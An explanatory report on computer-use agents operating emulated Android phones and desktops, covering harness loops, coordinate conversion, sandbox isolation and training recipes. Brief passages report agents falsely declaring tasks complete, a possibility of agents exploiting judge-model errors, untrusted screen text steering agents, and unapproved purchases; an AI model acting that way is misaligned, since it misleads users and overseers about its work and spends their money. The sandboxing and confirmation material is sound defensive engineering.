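# Computer-use agents on desktops and phones, and the safety case for running them in an emulator

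## What are computer-use agents and emulators?

A computer-use agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, operates software through its graphical interface of windows, buttons and menus. The model receives a picture of the screen and responds with an action such as a click, a tap or typed text. An emulator is software that imitates a complete device, in this report mostly an Android phone, on a different kind of computer. One reason to run an agent in an emulator is that it can press the wrong button, and most people would rather that happened on an imitation phone than on the machine that holds their files.

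Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* suggests that phone owners try the request "Add milk and eggs to my grocery cart". An agent with this task might start from a picture of the home screen and respond with an instruction to open the shop's app. The next picture shows the shop's front page. The agent then asks to tap the search box, type "milk", and tap the plus sign beside one of the cartons listed. It gets a new picture after each step, so it can tell whether the action worked. It adds the eggs the same way. In Google's version, the agent leaves placing the order to the owner, who can also watch live and take over at any point.

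The agent works from what is on the screen and can't see the shop's stock list or the code behind the plus sign. If two cartons look alike at thumbnail size, it may well choose the wrong one. Google warns that an agent can make this sort of error, such as tapping the wrong item or entering the wrong quantity, and can also do something worse, which is to make a purchase the owner never approved.

An ordinary program called the harness takes each screenshot, sends it to the model and carries out the action the model returns, so the model never acts on the device directly. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) write the system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which the actions take effect (an emulator, for example), and U the user or institution that delegates the authority to act. They insist on separating these parts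 because a change to the harness can change the results while the model stays the same, which means a success rate describes the model and harness together.

### Chatbots, macros and agents without a screen

A chatbot takes in text and returns text, so its mistakes affect nothing outside the conversation until a person acts on them. An agent acts directly, for example by adding milk to a shopping cart.

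Macros also change things, and people used them and other scripts to automate phones long before language models could read a screen. A macro replays fixed steps, such as tapping a particular spot and typing a particular word. If the shop moves its search box, the macro taps whatever is now in the old spot. *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation* (2025), a survey of the field, identifies this inflexibility as the weakness of the older methods. However, a macro's owner can read every step before running it. This isn't possible with an agent, because the model chooses the steps as it runs, based on whatever the screen shows, including text that a stranger put there.

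Other agents use an API (application programming interface) instead of the screen. An API is a set of commands that lets one program use another, and many online services publish one. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) gives the example of adding a one-hour meeting to Google Calendar at 4 p.m. on 8 March. An agent that uses the API can send a single command containing the title, start time and length. An agent that uses the screen has to open the calendar, find 8 March, select the four o'clock slot, type a title, check the length and save. As Zhu and Cai point out, the service can also police API commands more easily, because it can authenticate the caller, check the request against a fixed format and keep a record of it.

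People still build agents that work through the screen, mostly because so much software offers agents no suitable API. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) describes both approaches on Android. With AppFunctions, an app's developer publishes functions that an agent can call directly. For example, when a user asks for pictures of their cat, Google's assistant Gemini calls a function in Samsung's gallery app and gets the photos back. For apps that don't publish such functions, Google is building a framework that operates the app's ordinary screens and requires no code from the developer. Gemini's phone feature uses the screen only when it has no direct connection to the app.

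An agent that works through the screen need not be less accurate than one that uses an API. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) tested successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash model on the same tasks through both kinds of interface. The scores were within four points of each other on a 100-point scale, and the screen scored higher in two of the four competitions that supplied the tasks. The comparison is narrow because both interfaces offered the same software operations, whereas a real API may offer one command for something that takes a dozen taps on the screen. The researchers expect efficiency to differ even where success does not.

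The last kind of related agent works by typing commands into a text window, the command line, as programmers do. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes it as a close relative of the screen-using agent, with the same cycle of observing and acting but different feedback. A command returns text and an exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, while a screen-using agent must work out from a screenshot whether anything went wrong. The paper also calls command-line actions far more consequential and harder to reverse. That is plausible for files, since one short command can delete a folder, but it seems too strong as a general rule because a tap on "Place order" or "Send" is about as hard to undo as any typed command.

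The term "computer-use agent" is used in different ways. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) includes agents that work through an API, a command line or a screen, while *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) includes only those that work through graphical interfaces. The narrower sense suits a discussion of emulators better, because an emulator provides the screen such an agent needs to view and tap. The distinction is less clear in real products, since some models write code to control a browser in one step and click on it in the next.

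### Host, guest, and what they share

Suppose the person who wants the groceries has a laptop that holds tax returns and family photographs, and its browser is signed in to her email. She wants an agent to do the shopping and must decide where to run it.

The laptop is the host, the real computer with its own operating system. A guest is a separate operating system running inside the host. A sandbox is any environment that restricts what a program inside it can read, change or reach. Sandboxes differ a good deal in how much they share with the host, mostly depending on whether they share its kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and every program must go through it to open a file or use the network.

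With no sandbox at all, the agent works on her own desktop and shares everything with her, tax returns and signed-in browser included.

The next step is a container, which gives the programs in it their own set of files. The tax returns are not among them unless she shares that folder. But when one of those programs opens a file, the request still goes to the laptop's kernel, which also serves everything else she runs.

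A virtual machine is a guest system with its own kernel. When a program inside it opens a file, the guest's kernel handles the request, and the guest's files don't include the user's tax returns. The guest and the host computer still share the physical hardware, the software that runs the virtual machine, and any folder or clipboard the user has chosen to connect.

An emulator is usually built on a virtual machine, so it shares about as much with the user's laptop as a virtual machine does. It differs in showing a whole phone, with a touchscreen, a home button and apps, in a window on the desktop. Only a physically separate device, such as a spare phone or a rented machine in a data centre, would share less, and even that may be on the same network.

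The most important step in this series is from container to virtual machine. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts sandboxes by where their boundary lies. The shared-kernel class includes containers and rule-based restrictions such as Seatbelt, which is part of Apple's macOS. The separate-kernel class includes full virtual machines and microVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines that start a minimal Linux kernel. The argument for a separate kernel is architectural. In a container, hostile code interacts directly with the host's kernel, and a flaw there may be enough to let the code escape. In a virtual machine, the code interacts directly only with the guest's kernel, and to reach the host it must also break through the software that runs the virtual machine.

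Prasakis accepts that containers isolate less well than microVMs but does not say the same of every shared-kernel method. Seatbelt, for example, enforces its policy inside the kernel, and how it compares with microVMs depends on which attacks are considered. This ordering ranks designs, but implementation also matters, so a badly configured virtual machine can be worse than a carefully configured container.

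Product labels are a poor guide to these distinctions. Google's *Computer use*, its documentation for developers building agents on Gemini, advises them to run the agent in "a sandboxed VM or container", as if the two were interchangeable. On a Mac, the popular container tools run containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so even a container has a separate kernel between it and the laptop. Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) says the grocery feature runs the app in a "secure, virtual window" on the phone, with access to limited apps only. That window is a sandbox by the definition above, but "virtual" does not necessarily mean it has its own kernel.

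### From test environments to general models

Emulated phones were first used in this field to train agents. *AndroidEnv* (Toyama, Hamel and colleagues, 2021) presented a platform from the AI company DeepMind on which agents could learn to use Android apps through a simulated touchscreen. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, improving through trial and error in pursuit of a reward, and the designers hoped that skills learned in a realistic simulation would carry over to real devices. Test environments for desktop computers came later. The best known, OSWorld, tests agents on tasks in complete operating systems, and in the original study the best agent completed fewer than one in eight tasks.

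Commercial developers followed on 22 October 2024, when the AI company Anthropic released a public beta that let developers direct its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called the capability "at times cumbersome and error-prone", listed scrolling, dragging and zooming as difficulties, and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. Willison (2024) noted the same day, in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, that "You provide the computer", so each developer had to decide which sandbox to use, if any.

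OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with the model Computer-Using Agent and a product built on it, Operator, which carried out web tasks for subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes how the model works from raw pixels, uses a virtual mouse and keyboard, and asks the user to confirm sensitive steps such as entering login details. Google's first offering to developers, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, was also a specialised model. It was meant mainly for web browsers, according to The Decoder's *New Google model to autonomously control browsers and mobile apps*.

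Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a general-purpose model that could use a computer among many other skills. OpenAI and Google started with specialised models, but by the middle of 2026 both had general-purpose ones that could operate a computer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes GPT-5.4 as the company's first general-purpose model with built-in computer use, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 sets new records on professional benchmarks* (2026) dates its release to 5 March. Google had announced its grocery, food-delivery and ride-hailing automation for Android phones eight days earlier. By June, Gemini 3.5 Flash also had built-in computer use, and Schmid (2026), in *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use*, published a short script that lets the model operate an Android emulator on a laptop. The script sends each tap to the emulator through ADB (Android Debug Bridge), the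 standard tool for sending commands from a computer to an Android device. The same script can operate a physical phone if given that phone's address, with no change to the agent, so any safety the emulator adds comes from the emulator rather than the agent.

A phone may be easier for the agent to use than a desktop. A phone app usually fills the screen and has buttons sized for a finger, while a desktop has overlapping windows and tiny icons. These differences help people, but only measurement can show whether they help a vision model, and by how much. Running the phone in an emulator separates the agent from the tax returns on the owner's laptop, but not from the shop. If she signs in to the grocery app on the emulated phone, any order the agent places there is a real order on her account, and she pays for it.

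## How does a model turn a screenshot into a click or a tap?

The model does only a small part of operating a phone. It receives an image and some text, and returns a few words and numbers that specify an action and a place on the screen. The harness does the rest, and Schmid's script for running Gemini on an Android emulator is short enough to follow step by step.

### One cycle on an emulated phone

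Suppose the laptop's owner runs this script with the request "Add milk and eggs to my grocery cart". The script starts the emulator if necessary, waits for Android to boot, and captures the screen with ADB. It sends the screenshot to Google's servers with her request and standing instructions, such as to scroll down before assuming something is missing. In the same message, it gives the model access to the phone version of the computer-use tool.

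The model's reply contains a function call, which names an action and gives its arguments in a fixed format, so an ordinary program can carry it out without interpreting a sentence. Here the call might be "click" with x = 500 and y = 250. In Google's current version of the tool, each call also has an "intent" field with a short explanation, such as "Tap the search box".

The harness converts the two numbers into a position in pixels and runs an ADB command that makes Android register a tap there. The harness then captures the screen again and sends the new picture back with a status of "ok" or "error". The model returns another call, perhaps to type "milk", and the cycle repeats until the model replies with ordinary text without a function call, which normally signals that the task is finished. If the model keeps making calls, the script stops after 100 turns.

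*Controlling Android with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 150 lines of Python* (2026) prints part of a real run in which the model played the word game Wordle in a browser on the emulator. Two pop-ups covered the board when the page loaded, and the model closed them with clicks at x = 884, y = 190 and x = 884, y = 256. It then spelled CRANE by tapping the letters on the game's keyboard, read the tile colours in the next screenshot, and solved the puzzle on its second guess. This run shows that the loop can work, but a single run is not enough to estimate its success rate.

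*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's side of the loop as a policy π(a_t | h_t, o_t, g, c). At step t, the policy gives an action a_t based on the current observation o_t, the information h_t kept from earlier steps, and the user's goal g and constraints c, such as "don't place the order". The observation is always partial. A screenshot of a shop's front page leaves out everything below the bottom edge of the screen, and it may be out of date by the time the tap arrives.

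### From grid to pixels

Gemini gives positions on a grid that runs from 0 to 999 in each direction, starting at the top left corner, whatever the size of the screen. The harness therefore needs the screen's width W and height H in pixels, and computes

pixel x = x / 1000 × W and pixel y = y / 1000 × H,

dropping any fraction. On a phone screen of 1080 by 2400 pixels, the grid point (500, 250) becomes (540, 600). One step on the grid covers about one pixel across and 2.4 pixels down, which is fine enough for any button made for a finger.

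The arithmetic is trivial, but a mistake in it can ruin every tap while the model does everything right. These are the results for the same grid point on the same phone:

| What the harness does | Where the tap lands |
|---|---|
| Converts correctly | 540, 600 |
| Uses a height of 1920 instead of 2400 | 540, 480 |
| Treats the grid numbers as pixels | 500, 250 |
| Swaps x and y | 270, 1200 |

The wrong height is a realistic mistake, because Schmid's script assumes a screen of 1080 by 1920 whenever it can't find the size in ADB's output. The tap then lands 120 pixels too high, and the error grows towards the bottom of the screen. A tap meant for a checkout button at grid height 950 lands at pixel 1824 instead of 2280, which is 456 pixels too high. Buttons near the top may still work, so a quick test could miss the fault.

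Anthropic's Claude instead returns coordinates in pixels of the screenshot it received, so a harness that shrinks the screenshot before sending it must scale the coordinates back up by the same ratio. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* warns that screenshots on a Mac often have twice the resolution of the coordinates used for clicking. If the harness doesn't correct for this, a click meant for the middle of the screen lands in the bottom right corner. The guide also warns that some Claude models silently shrink images above a size limit, which can introduce a scaling ratio the developer doesn't know about.

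Coordinates are harder to keep track of on desktop screens. According to Anthropic, a 16-inch MacBook Pro captures its screen at 3456 by 2234 pixels, and Claude's tool for that computer reduces the picture to about 1372 by 887. With two captured pixels for each unit of click coordinates, those coordinates would run to 1728 across, so the same button has three different positions depending on the scale. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes mixing such scales as a common failure, and its software converts every position to a single scale before the model receives it.

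### What the model may ask for

Google's tool gives the model ten actions on a phone. It can open an app, list the installed apps, tap, press and hold, drag, type, press a key, go back, wait, or ask for a screenshot. The desktop version has seventeen actions, including right-clicks, triple clicks and key combinations. The phone version has no scroll action, but dragging up the screen has the same effect.

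Each action needs code in the harness that performs it. For example, Schmid's script performs a long press as a swipe that starts and ends at the same point. If an action is missing, the agent may recognise what it should do but be unable to do it. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened when its agent had to attach a document or long-press an item to bring up its details.

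Developers can also change a model's list of actions to suit the device. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) describes how the company used emulated phones to test a model built mainly for browsers. The company removed eight actions, such as going to a web address, and added three, for opening an app, pressing and holding, and returning to the home screen. The testers instructed Claude not to use the eleven mouse and keyboard actions in its tool that had no equivalent on the test phone.

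Some harnesses accept whole programs instead of single actions. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends letting the model write code that operates the interface, and keeps the click-by-click tool as an alternative. In a single call, the code can fill in a form, repeat a step twenty times and react to what it finds. Chen and colleagues point out that larger actions save steps and are often easier to log, but each mistake can do more damage. The choice of where to run the agent matters more when it writes code, because code can do anything its environment permits, whereas a tap can do only what the button under it does.

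### Three ways to read a screen

The model in the grocery example receives only the screenshot. Other agents receive a list of what is on the screen, and some receive both.

The list usually comes from the accessibility tree, which the operating system maintains for screen readers and other aids for disabled users. An entry might describe a button called "Add to cart", its position, whether it is enabled, and that it can be pressed. Web pages have a similar structure. The model can pick an entry by name, and the harness works out the coordinates. Some systems can also press the button through the operating system, without a click.

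App developers have to supply the information, and many don't do it well. A shopping-trolley icon may appear in the tree as a button without a name. *Controlling Android with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 150 lines of Python* notes that games, and web pages shown inside apps, often expose nothing to this kind of tool. The tree can also contain too much, since it may include hidden or off-screen items. When Liu and colleagues had an agent schedule a meeting in Zoom, their software recorded 468 elements while the date picker was open.

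A parser is a separate program that recovers some of this structure from the screenshot, even when the app exposes no tree. It recognises text, finds likely buttons and icons, and gives the model a list of them or a copy of the screenshot with each one marked. If the parser overlooks the plus sign beside the eggs, the model has no entry for it, and if the parser mislabels the sign, the model may choose it with complete confidence. Chen and colleagues identify this as the typical failure of the approach.

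A model that works from a raw screenshot doesn't rely on an intermediate list that could contain errors. It receives the trolley icon, the photograph of the eggs and the layout, much as a person would. But the picture can lack information the model needs. Liu and colleagues give the example of the word "Send", which may belong to a button that works, a button the app has disabled, or a plain label. Apps often show disabled buttons in grey, but some use grey for buttons that work. A screenshot also doesn't always show which text box will receive the next keystroke.

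Two experiments suggest how much the extra information helps, though neither compares all three methods. Zhang and colleagues ran 75 everyday tasks in 25 Android apps on an emulator, first with a text version of the screen's structure and then with that text plus a screenshot. The older model GPT-4o completed 20 tasks with text alone and 24 with both, while the reasoning model o4-mini completed 22 and 25. Adding screenshots made the runs about 25 times as expensive.

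The experiment gave the pictures little chance to help, because the agent could act only on elements in the text version. A button missing from the text stayed out of reach even when it was plainly visible. In every condition, failure to retrieve the app's interface ended at least 30% of the runs early. One missing element was the search bar in Google Books, which an agent that taps by coordinates, as Gemini does, could still have tried to tap.

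Liu and colleagues wrote software that adds structure to existing Mac agents. It uses the accessibility tree first, recognised text where the tree fails, and the screenshot for everything else. It raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex agent from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was ten percentage points on tasks where the apps had useful trees and under six on the others.

The paper also reports gains for four agents on a smaller set of 96 tasks, but these figures overstate the improvement. For each task, the score with the new software is the best of three results, one of which is the result without it. This score can't fall below the baseline, and the extra attempts would tend to raise it even if the software were useless. The Codex comparison doesn't have this problem, although the paper gives no margin of error for it.

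The two results are reasonably consistent. A good tree helps, but an agent that depends on it does very badly when it is missing. An agent that can also use screenshots has a fallback. Chen and colleagues warn that a model trained with a clean list of elements may do well in tests but badly when it has only screenshots to work from.

### Deciding what to press, and finding it

To add the eggs, an agent has to decide to press the plus sign beside the right carton next. It also has to find that plus sign among several identical ones. The first task is called planning and the second grounding, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

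The intent that Gemini attaches to each action helps to distinguish planning errors from grounding errors. If the agent should add eggs but taps the butter, the intent "Add the eggs" points to a grounding error, and "Add the butter" points to a planning error. A coordinate conversion error in the harness looks like a grounding error, so a developer should rule that out first.

Zhang and colleagues found that agents made planning errors even when the screen elements they needed were available. When creating a contact, agents confused the surname and phone number fields. When asked to set a 25-minute timer, an agent repeatedly chose the 5 before the 2.

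In Schmid's script, one model does both jobs. This is simple, requires only one call per step, and gives the model the whole task as context when it looks for the plus sign. Chen and colleagues say such designs can make it hard to tell whether text recognition, location or reasoning failed, because all three happen inside one model.

Other designs use two models. A planner writes a description such as "the plus sign beside the box of twelve eggs", and a specialist grounding model takes that description and the screenshot and returns coordinates. The developer can replace or retrain either model separately. However, the second model adds an extra call and another source of error, since the description may be too vague. If the screen shows six plus signs, "the plus sign" doesn't identify which one to click, and a grounding model that never receives the shopping list has no way to work it out.

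Liu and colleagues separate the two jobs without a second model. Their software gives the agent a list of candidates, the agent chooses one, and the software determines how to press it. Which design is better is a separate question from how accurately models find small targets and whether phones make that easier.

### Memory, waiting and checking

The agent needs a record of what it has done, because a single screenshot doesn't show whether the milk is already in the cart. In Schmid's script, Google's servers keep this record. Each message includes the identifier of the previous exchange, so the harness sends only the latest result and screenshot.

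The record grows quickly because every action adds an image, and images take a lot of compute to process. A common solution is to keep the last few screenshots and summarize everything earlier in text, for example "milk added, now searching for eggs". But the summary may leave out something that matters. Chen and colleagues are most concerned about losing constraints. An agent has to remember an instruction such as "draft, do not send" for dozens of steps, and if it forgets, it may go on working smoothly towards the wrong result.

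Timing also causes problems. Schmid's script captures the screen as soon as ADB has carried out the command, without waiting for the app to respond. If the shop is still loading, the model receives a blank or half-drawn page and has to request a wait, which lasts one second by default. Google's browser example instead gives the page up to five seconds to load and then waits one more second.

Waiting longer makes the agent slower but doesn't remove the problem, because the screen can also change while the model is computing its answer. A banner might load above the list and push everything down, so a tap aimed at the eggs opens an advertisement. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. It matters more with slow agents. Zhang and colleagues' fastest configuration took 22.5 seconds per step, partly because of delays in the emulator and in communication with it.

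The agent also has to check that its action worked. The status "ok" in Schmid's script means only that the command ran without an error, so a tap on an empty part of the screen also returns "ok". To tell whether the tap worked, the agent has to look at the next screenshot, where the number beside the cart should have gone from one to two. Liu and colleagues make this check a separate step after every action that changes something, and have the software record when the evidence that the action worked is weak.

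An agent's own assessment isn't enough to establish whether it completed a task. Zhang and colleagues' system had a component for judging its progress, but it sometimes marked tasks as successful when they were incomplete or had failed, so the researchers checked the outcome of all 300 runs by hand.

### Handing control back

Some actions should wait for the user's approval. Google's service can mark an action as requiring confirmation, under policies that cover payments, messages, new accounts and changes to sensitive records, among other things. The harness is then supposed to ask the user before acting. Google also suggests instructing the agent to do all the preparation and stop just before the final button. In the grocery example, the user would come back to a full cart, with the "Place order" button not yet pressed.

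This protection depends on the harness. Schmid's script approves every such request automatically, which he labels a shortcut for the demonstration, and it does so after performing the tap. Anyone who used the script unchanged for real shopping would have no confirmation step. Schmid tells developers to add one before using it for real tasks.

A developer can also give the model an extra action for requesting help. Google's example, "yield_to_user", lets the agent stop and ask for something it doesn't have, such as a login code. The user can also interrupt Claude when it operates their own Mac by pressing Escape, which stops the current action and gives them back the screen.

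### Where the harness runs

Schmid's script runs on the laptop, outside the emulator. It runs under the owner's account, so it can generally open any file she can, including the tax returns. It also starts the emulator and ADB, and holds the key to her Gemini account. The emulator doesn't restrict any of this because it restricts only what runs inside it.

The model runs on Google's servers and has none of these powers directly. It can affect the laptop only through requests that the harness carries out. OpenAI describes the same arrangement for a rented desktop, where the harness operates the sandbox and the model has no connection to it. If the harness can turn requests only into taps, keystrokes and other actions on the emulated phone, even a model that follows a stranger's instructions has no direct way to open the tax returns.

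Schmid's script comes close to that but doesn't enforce it. When a function call arrives, the script looks up the name among all the functions in its ADB component without first checking it against the ten permitted actions. One of the component's internal functions passes any command to ADB, which can copy files from the laptop to the phone. Google's service shouldn't return a call with that name, so this is a weakness in the code and not a known attack. A few lines that reject any name outside the list would fix it.

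Other harnesses deliberately give the model more tools. The opening example in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* provides a text editor and a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard. If a developer copied that set-up and ran the commands on the laptop, then however well the emulator worked, an agent could delete her photographs without touching the emulated phone.

Those commands therefore also need a sandbox. A developer can run them inside the guest or in a separate container or virtual machine, but they can still reach anything the developer connects to that sandbox. OpenAI advises against giving its container access to personal files, credentials or the Docker socket, which lets a program control the container software on the host.

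## How are these agents trained?

Developers usually build a computer-use agent from a general model that can already handle pictures and text. They teach it to find things on a screen, have it imitate recorded tasks, and then let it improve by trial and error. Emulators and virtual machines matter most for the trial and error, because the agent needs an environment where it can fail thousands of times.

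### Captions and target boxes

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns from enormous numbers of images paired with text, such as a photograph of a milk carton with a caption describing it. This teaches the model to read and recognise objects, but gives it little practice at naming an exact position on a screen.

Grounding data provides that practice. Each example contains a screenshot, an instruction and a box around the correct target. For the grocery app, the instruction might be "add the twelve eggs" and the box might run from (880, 600) to (960, 640). *Ferret-UI Lite* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) describes a small agent from Apple. Because some datasets mark a single point instead of a box, the team converted every box to its centre, which for the eggs would be (920, 620).

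Grounding examples are easy to collect because the code behind a web page or app often records where each button is. Apple's training data, nearly all of it for grounding, consisted of about 21.7 million examples from web pages, 5.3 million from phones and 1.7 million from desktops.

Grounding alone doesn't produce an agent. In *AgentCPM-GUI*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a phone model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 12 million examples at this stage. Afterwards, the model located buttons well but still struggled to write a valid function call or choose the right type of action.

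### Imitating recorded tasks

The next stage uses trajectories, which are recordings of whole tasks. A person or another agent does the shopping while software saves each screen and action. Each step becomes one training example. The model receives the request, the current screenshot and the earlier actions, and learns to produce the recorded next action, such as Tap(x=920, y=620). This is called supervised fine-tuning. For AgentCPM-GUI, researchers collected 55,000 trajectories in more than 30 Chinese apps, about 470,000 steps in all.

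A recording shows what someone did but not why. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the missing reasoning for each human action, including a short plan, a longer discussion of the screen and a check on progress. Their small model then learned to write similar reasoning before acting.

Recordings made by competent people contain few mistakes, so an agent that imitates them gets little practice at recovering from one. Apple's team added mistakes to the recordings, for example by replacing a correct final step with a pointless swipe and then adding the steps needed to correct it. They also used several models to make new recordings on running devices. One model invented tasks of increasing difficulty, others planned and carried out the steps, and a critic model assessed the results.

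Failed runs can also contain steps worth training on. An agent that missed the eggs on a shopping list may still have searched for the milk correctly. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes a judge model that picks out the steps that advanced the task or recovered from an error. Training on these steps worked at least as well as training on complete runs that a checking program had passed.

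### Scoring one action

Imitation learning trains the model to copy recorded actions. If a recorded tap is at the exact centre of a button, training pushes the model towards that point, even though a tap anywhere on the button would work. Reinforcement learning instead uses a score, called the reward. The model produces several answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The simplest version needs no device, because it compares each answer with a recording. In AgentCPM-GUI, a malformed answer scores −1, a well-formed but wrong one 0 and a correct one 1, and any tap inside the target box is correct. Apple's reward has two parts. Choosing the right type of action earns 2 points if the action needs no further details, as with going back, and 1 point if it does. A tap can then earn up to one more point for its position:

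max(1 − 0.5 × (|x − x_t| / w + |y − y_t| / h), 0)

Here (x_t, y_t) is the centre of the target, and w and h are its width and height. A tap at the centre scores 1, and a tap halfway up the right edge scores 0.75. A tap one full width to the right of the centre still scores 0.5, even though it misses the target. In Apple's tests, this partial credit worked better than an all-or-nothing score, presumably because it distinguishes a near miss from a wild one. Rewarding only the type of action made the agent substantially worse.

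The benefit of reinforcement learning depends on what the model has already learned. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that it raised the share of exactly correct steps from 61.1% to 76.4% on one set of Android tasks, but slightly lowered scores on two of their five test sets. They attribute this to the large and varied recordings available for those two sets, which left little for reinforcement learning to add.

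Comparing single actions with a recording can mark a valid action as wrong. If the person in the recording searched for eggs first, an agent that searches for milk first gets no credit. An action can also look sensible on the current screen but leave the agent unable to finish the task.

### Scoring the whole task

The remedy is to let the agent attempt the whole task on a running device and then score the result. A training example now consists of a starting state, a request and a program that checks the result. For the groceries, the starting state might be a shop app with an empty cart, and the program would check that the cart contains milk and eggs at the end. The reward is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails.

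Alibaba's team uses a variant of a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The agent attempts the same task K times, and attempt i receives a reward r_i. Training then uses the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε),

where the mean and standard deviation cover all K attempts, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training makes the actions in the two successful runs more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. The team therefore concentrates on tasks that the agent completes some of the time, and occasionally retries the hopeless ones in case they have come within reach.

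Training these agents takes a huge number of attempts, and one phone can run only a few at a time. Alibaba runs up to 10,000 simulated environments at once.

The attempts also have to start from the same state. If the first attempt leaves milk in the cart, the second is a different task. Software can restore a simulated phone automatically, but a person may have to restore a real one by hand. *MobileGym* (2026), which presents a phone simulator for training, cites manual restoration as one reason for trying only a small sample from a set of 189 tasks on a physical phone.

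Finally, a program can check the result of a task on a simulated phone by inspecting the phone's files and databases, but it usually can't inspect a real shop's records. On real phones, Alibaba's team had five judge models examine the screenshots and vote. The result matched human experts' verdicts on 92.8% of 666 runs. This is good enough for many purposes, but an agent trained against such a judge might learn to exploit its mistakes.

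Not all of these training environments are strictly emulators. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) used a pool of Android Virtual Devices, the emulated phones that come with Google's developer tools. Alibaba's team found emulators hard to run in such numbers and moved its phone tasks to redroid, which runs Android in a container on the host's kernel. Its desktop tasks run in virtual machines. A company training on its own servers can reasonably give up some isolation for scale, but a container isn't necessarily the right choice for someone's laptop.

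### A large recipe: Qwen-UI-Agent

The main version of Qwen-UI-Agent has 27 billion parameters. Alibaba's team fine-tuned separate expert models for different settings, such as phones, desktops and web browsers, and merged them into one. To preserve the model's general abilities, they mixed in ordinary questions that the starting model could already answer. Questions that the starting model had got wrong were much less effective.

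Next came reinforcement learning on single actions, aimed at six recurring errors. These included confusing similar icons, repeating a useless action, and stopping before the final "Save" or "Send". The reward for an action is

r = F × (w_type C + w_arg C Q − λ_sens S − λ_rep L).

F is 1 if the format is valid and 0 otherwise. C measures whether the action type is right, and Q measures the quality of the action's details, such as the position of a tap. S penalises incorrect sensitive actions, L penalises repetition, and the remaining symbols are weights.

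The success rate rose from 72.9% to 82.4% on the team's test of repetitive loops, and by 3.8 to 6.3 percentage points on four other tests, each for a different error. Improvement on these tests is expected because they cover the same errors as the training data, but the team also reports a gain of more than 7% in overall task success.

The recordings contained few examples of some actions, such as a long press or a question to the user. The team doubled these actions' share of the training data to about 40%, and the average reward on them rose from 71.5% to 77.9%. This matters for safety as well as success, because an agent that has rarely practised asking the user may click instead.

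Other AI agents did much of the preparation for reinforcement learning on whole tasks. They filled simulated phones with plausible personal data, such as a doctoral student's matching emails, photos and calendar entries. A language model wrote tasks to fit this data, and coding agents wrote programs to check whether the tasks had been completed. The team tested each program on runs by several models and ended up with about 10,000 tasks with working checks.

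This stage changed how the agent finished its work. In one desktop task, the earlier version created a chart with a script and declared success, although the chart was empty. The later version reopened the file, found that a leftover copy of the application would overwrite the chart, closed that copy and tried again. Across the OSWorld desktop tasks, the rate of false claims of success fell by 11.2%. The reward gave no points for checking, so the agent probably learned to check because runs that included a check passed more often.

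### A small recipe: Ferret-UI Lite

Apple's Ferret-UI Lite has 3 billion parameters, few enough to run on the user's own device, so screenshots can stay private and the agent can work offline. Yang and colleagues added their training methods one at a time and measured the effect on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on an emulated phone, averaging the results over five runs.

| Training | Tasks completed |
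|---|---|
| Human recordings only | 13.7% |
| With a short plan before each action | 15.8% |
| With longer reasoning | 19.6% |
| With 5,000 synthetic trajectories as well | 20.3% |
| With 17,000 synthetic trajectories | 25.2% |
| With reinforcement learning as well | 28.0% |

Reasoning and synthetic data each added more than five percentage points. Reinforcement learning added 2.8 points, or about three tasks out of 116. However, Apple used only the single-action kind, so the result is weak evidence of how much a small model could gain from practice on running devices.

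Later small models did get that practice. *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 128 containerised Android devices, and *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* did something similar with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Writing out reasoning takes time, which Apple's table doesn't show. In *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that a phone's AI chip read text about 82 times as fast as it generated text. Their agent usually picks an action from a labelled list without writing out its reasoning, which cut the time per step by up to 85%. A small agent that relies on long written reasoning to succeed may therefore be slow on the phone it was meant for.

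### What simulated apps leave out

Alibaba's team runs the servers behind the 20 apps on its simulated phone, so it can reset everything. A real shop changes its app without warning, shows advertisements, and may require a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. An emulator can run the real shop's app, but resetting the emulator wouldn't cancel an order already on the shop's servers.

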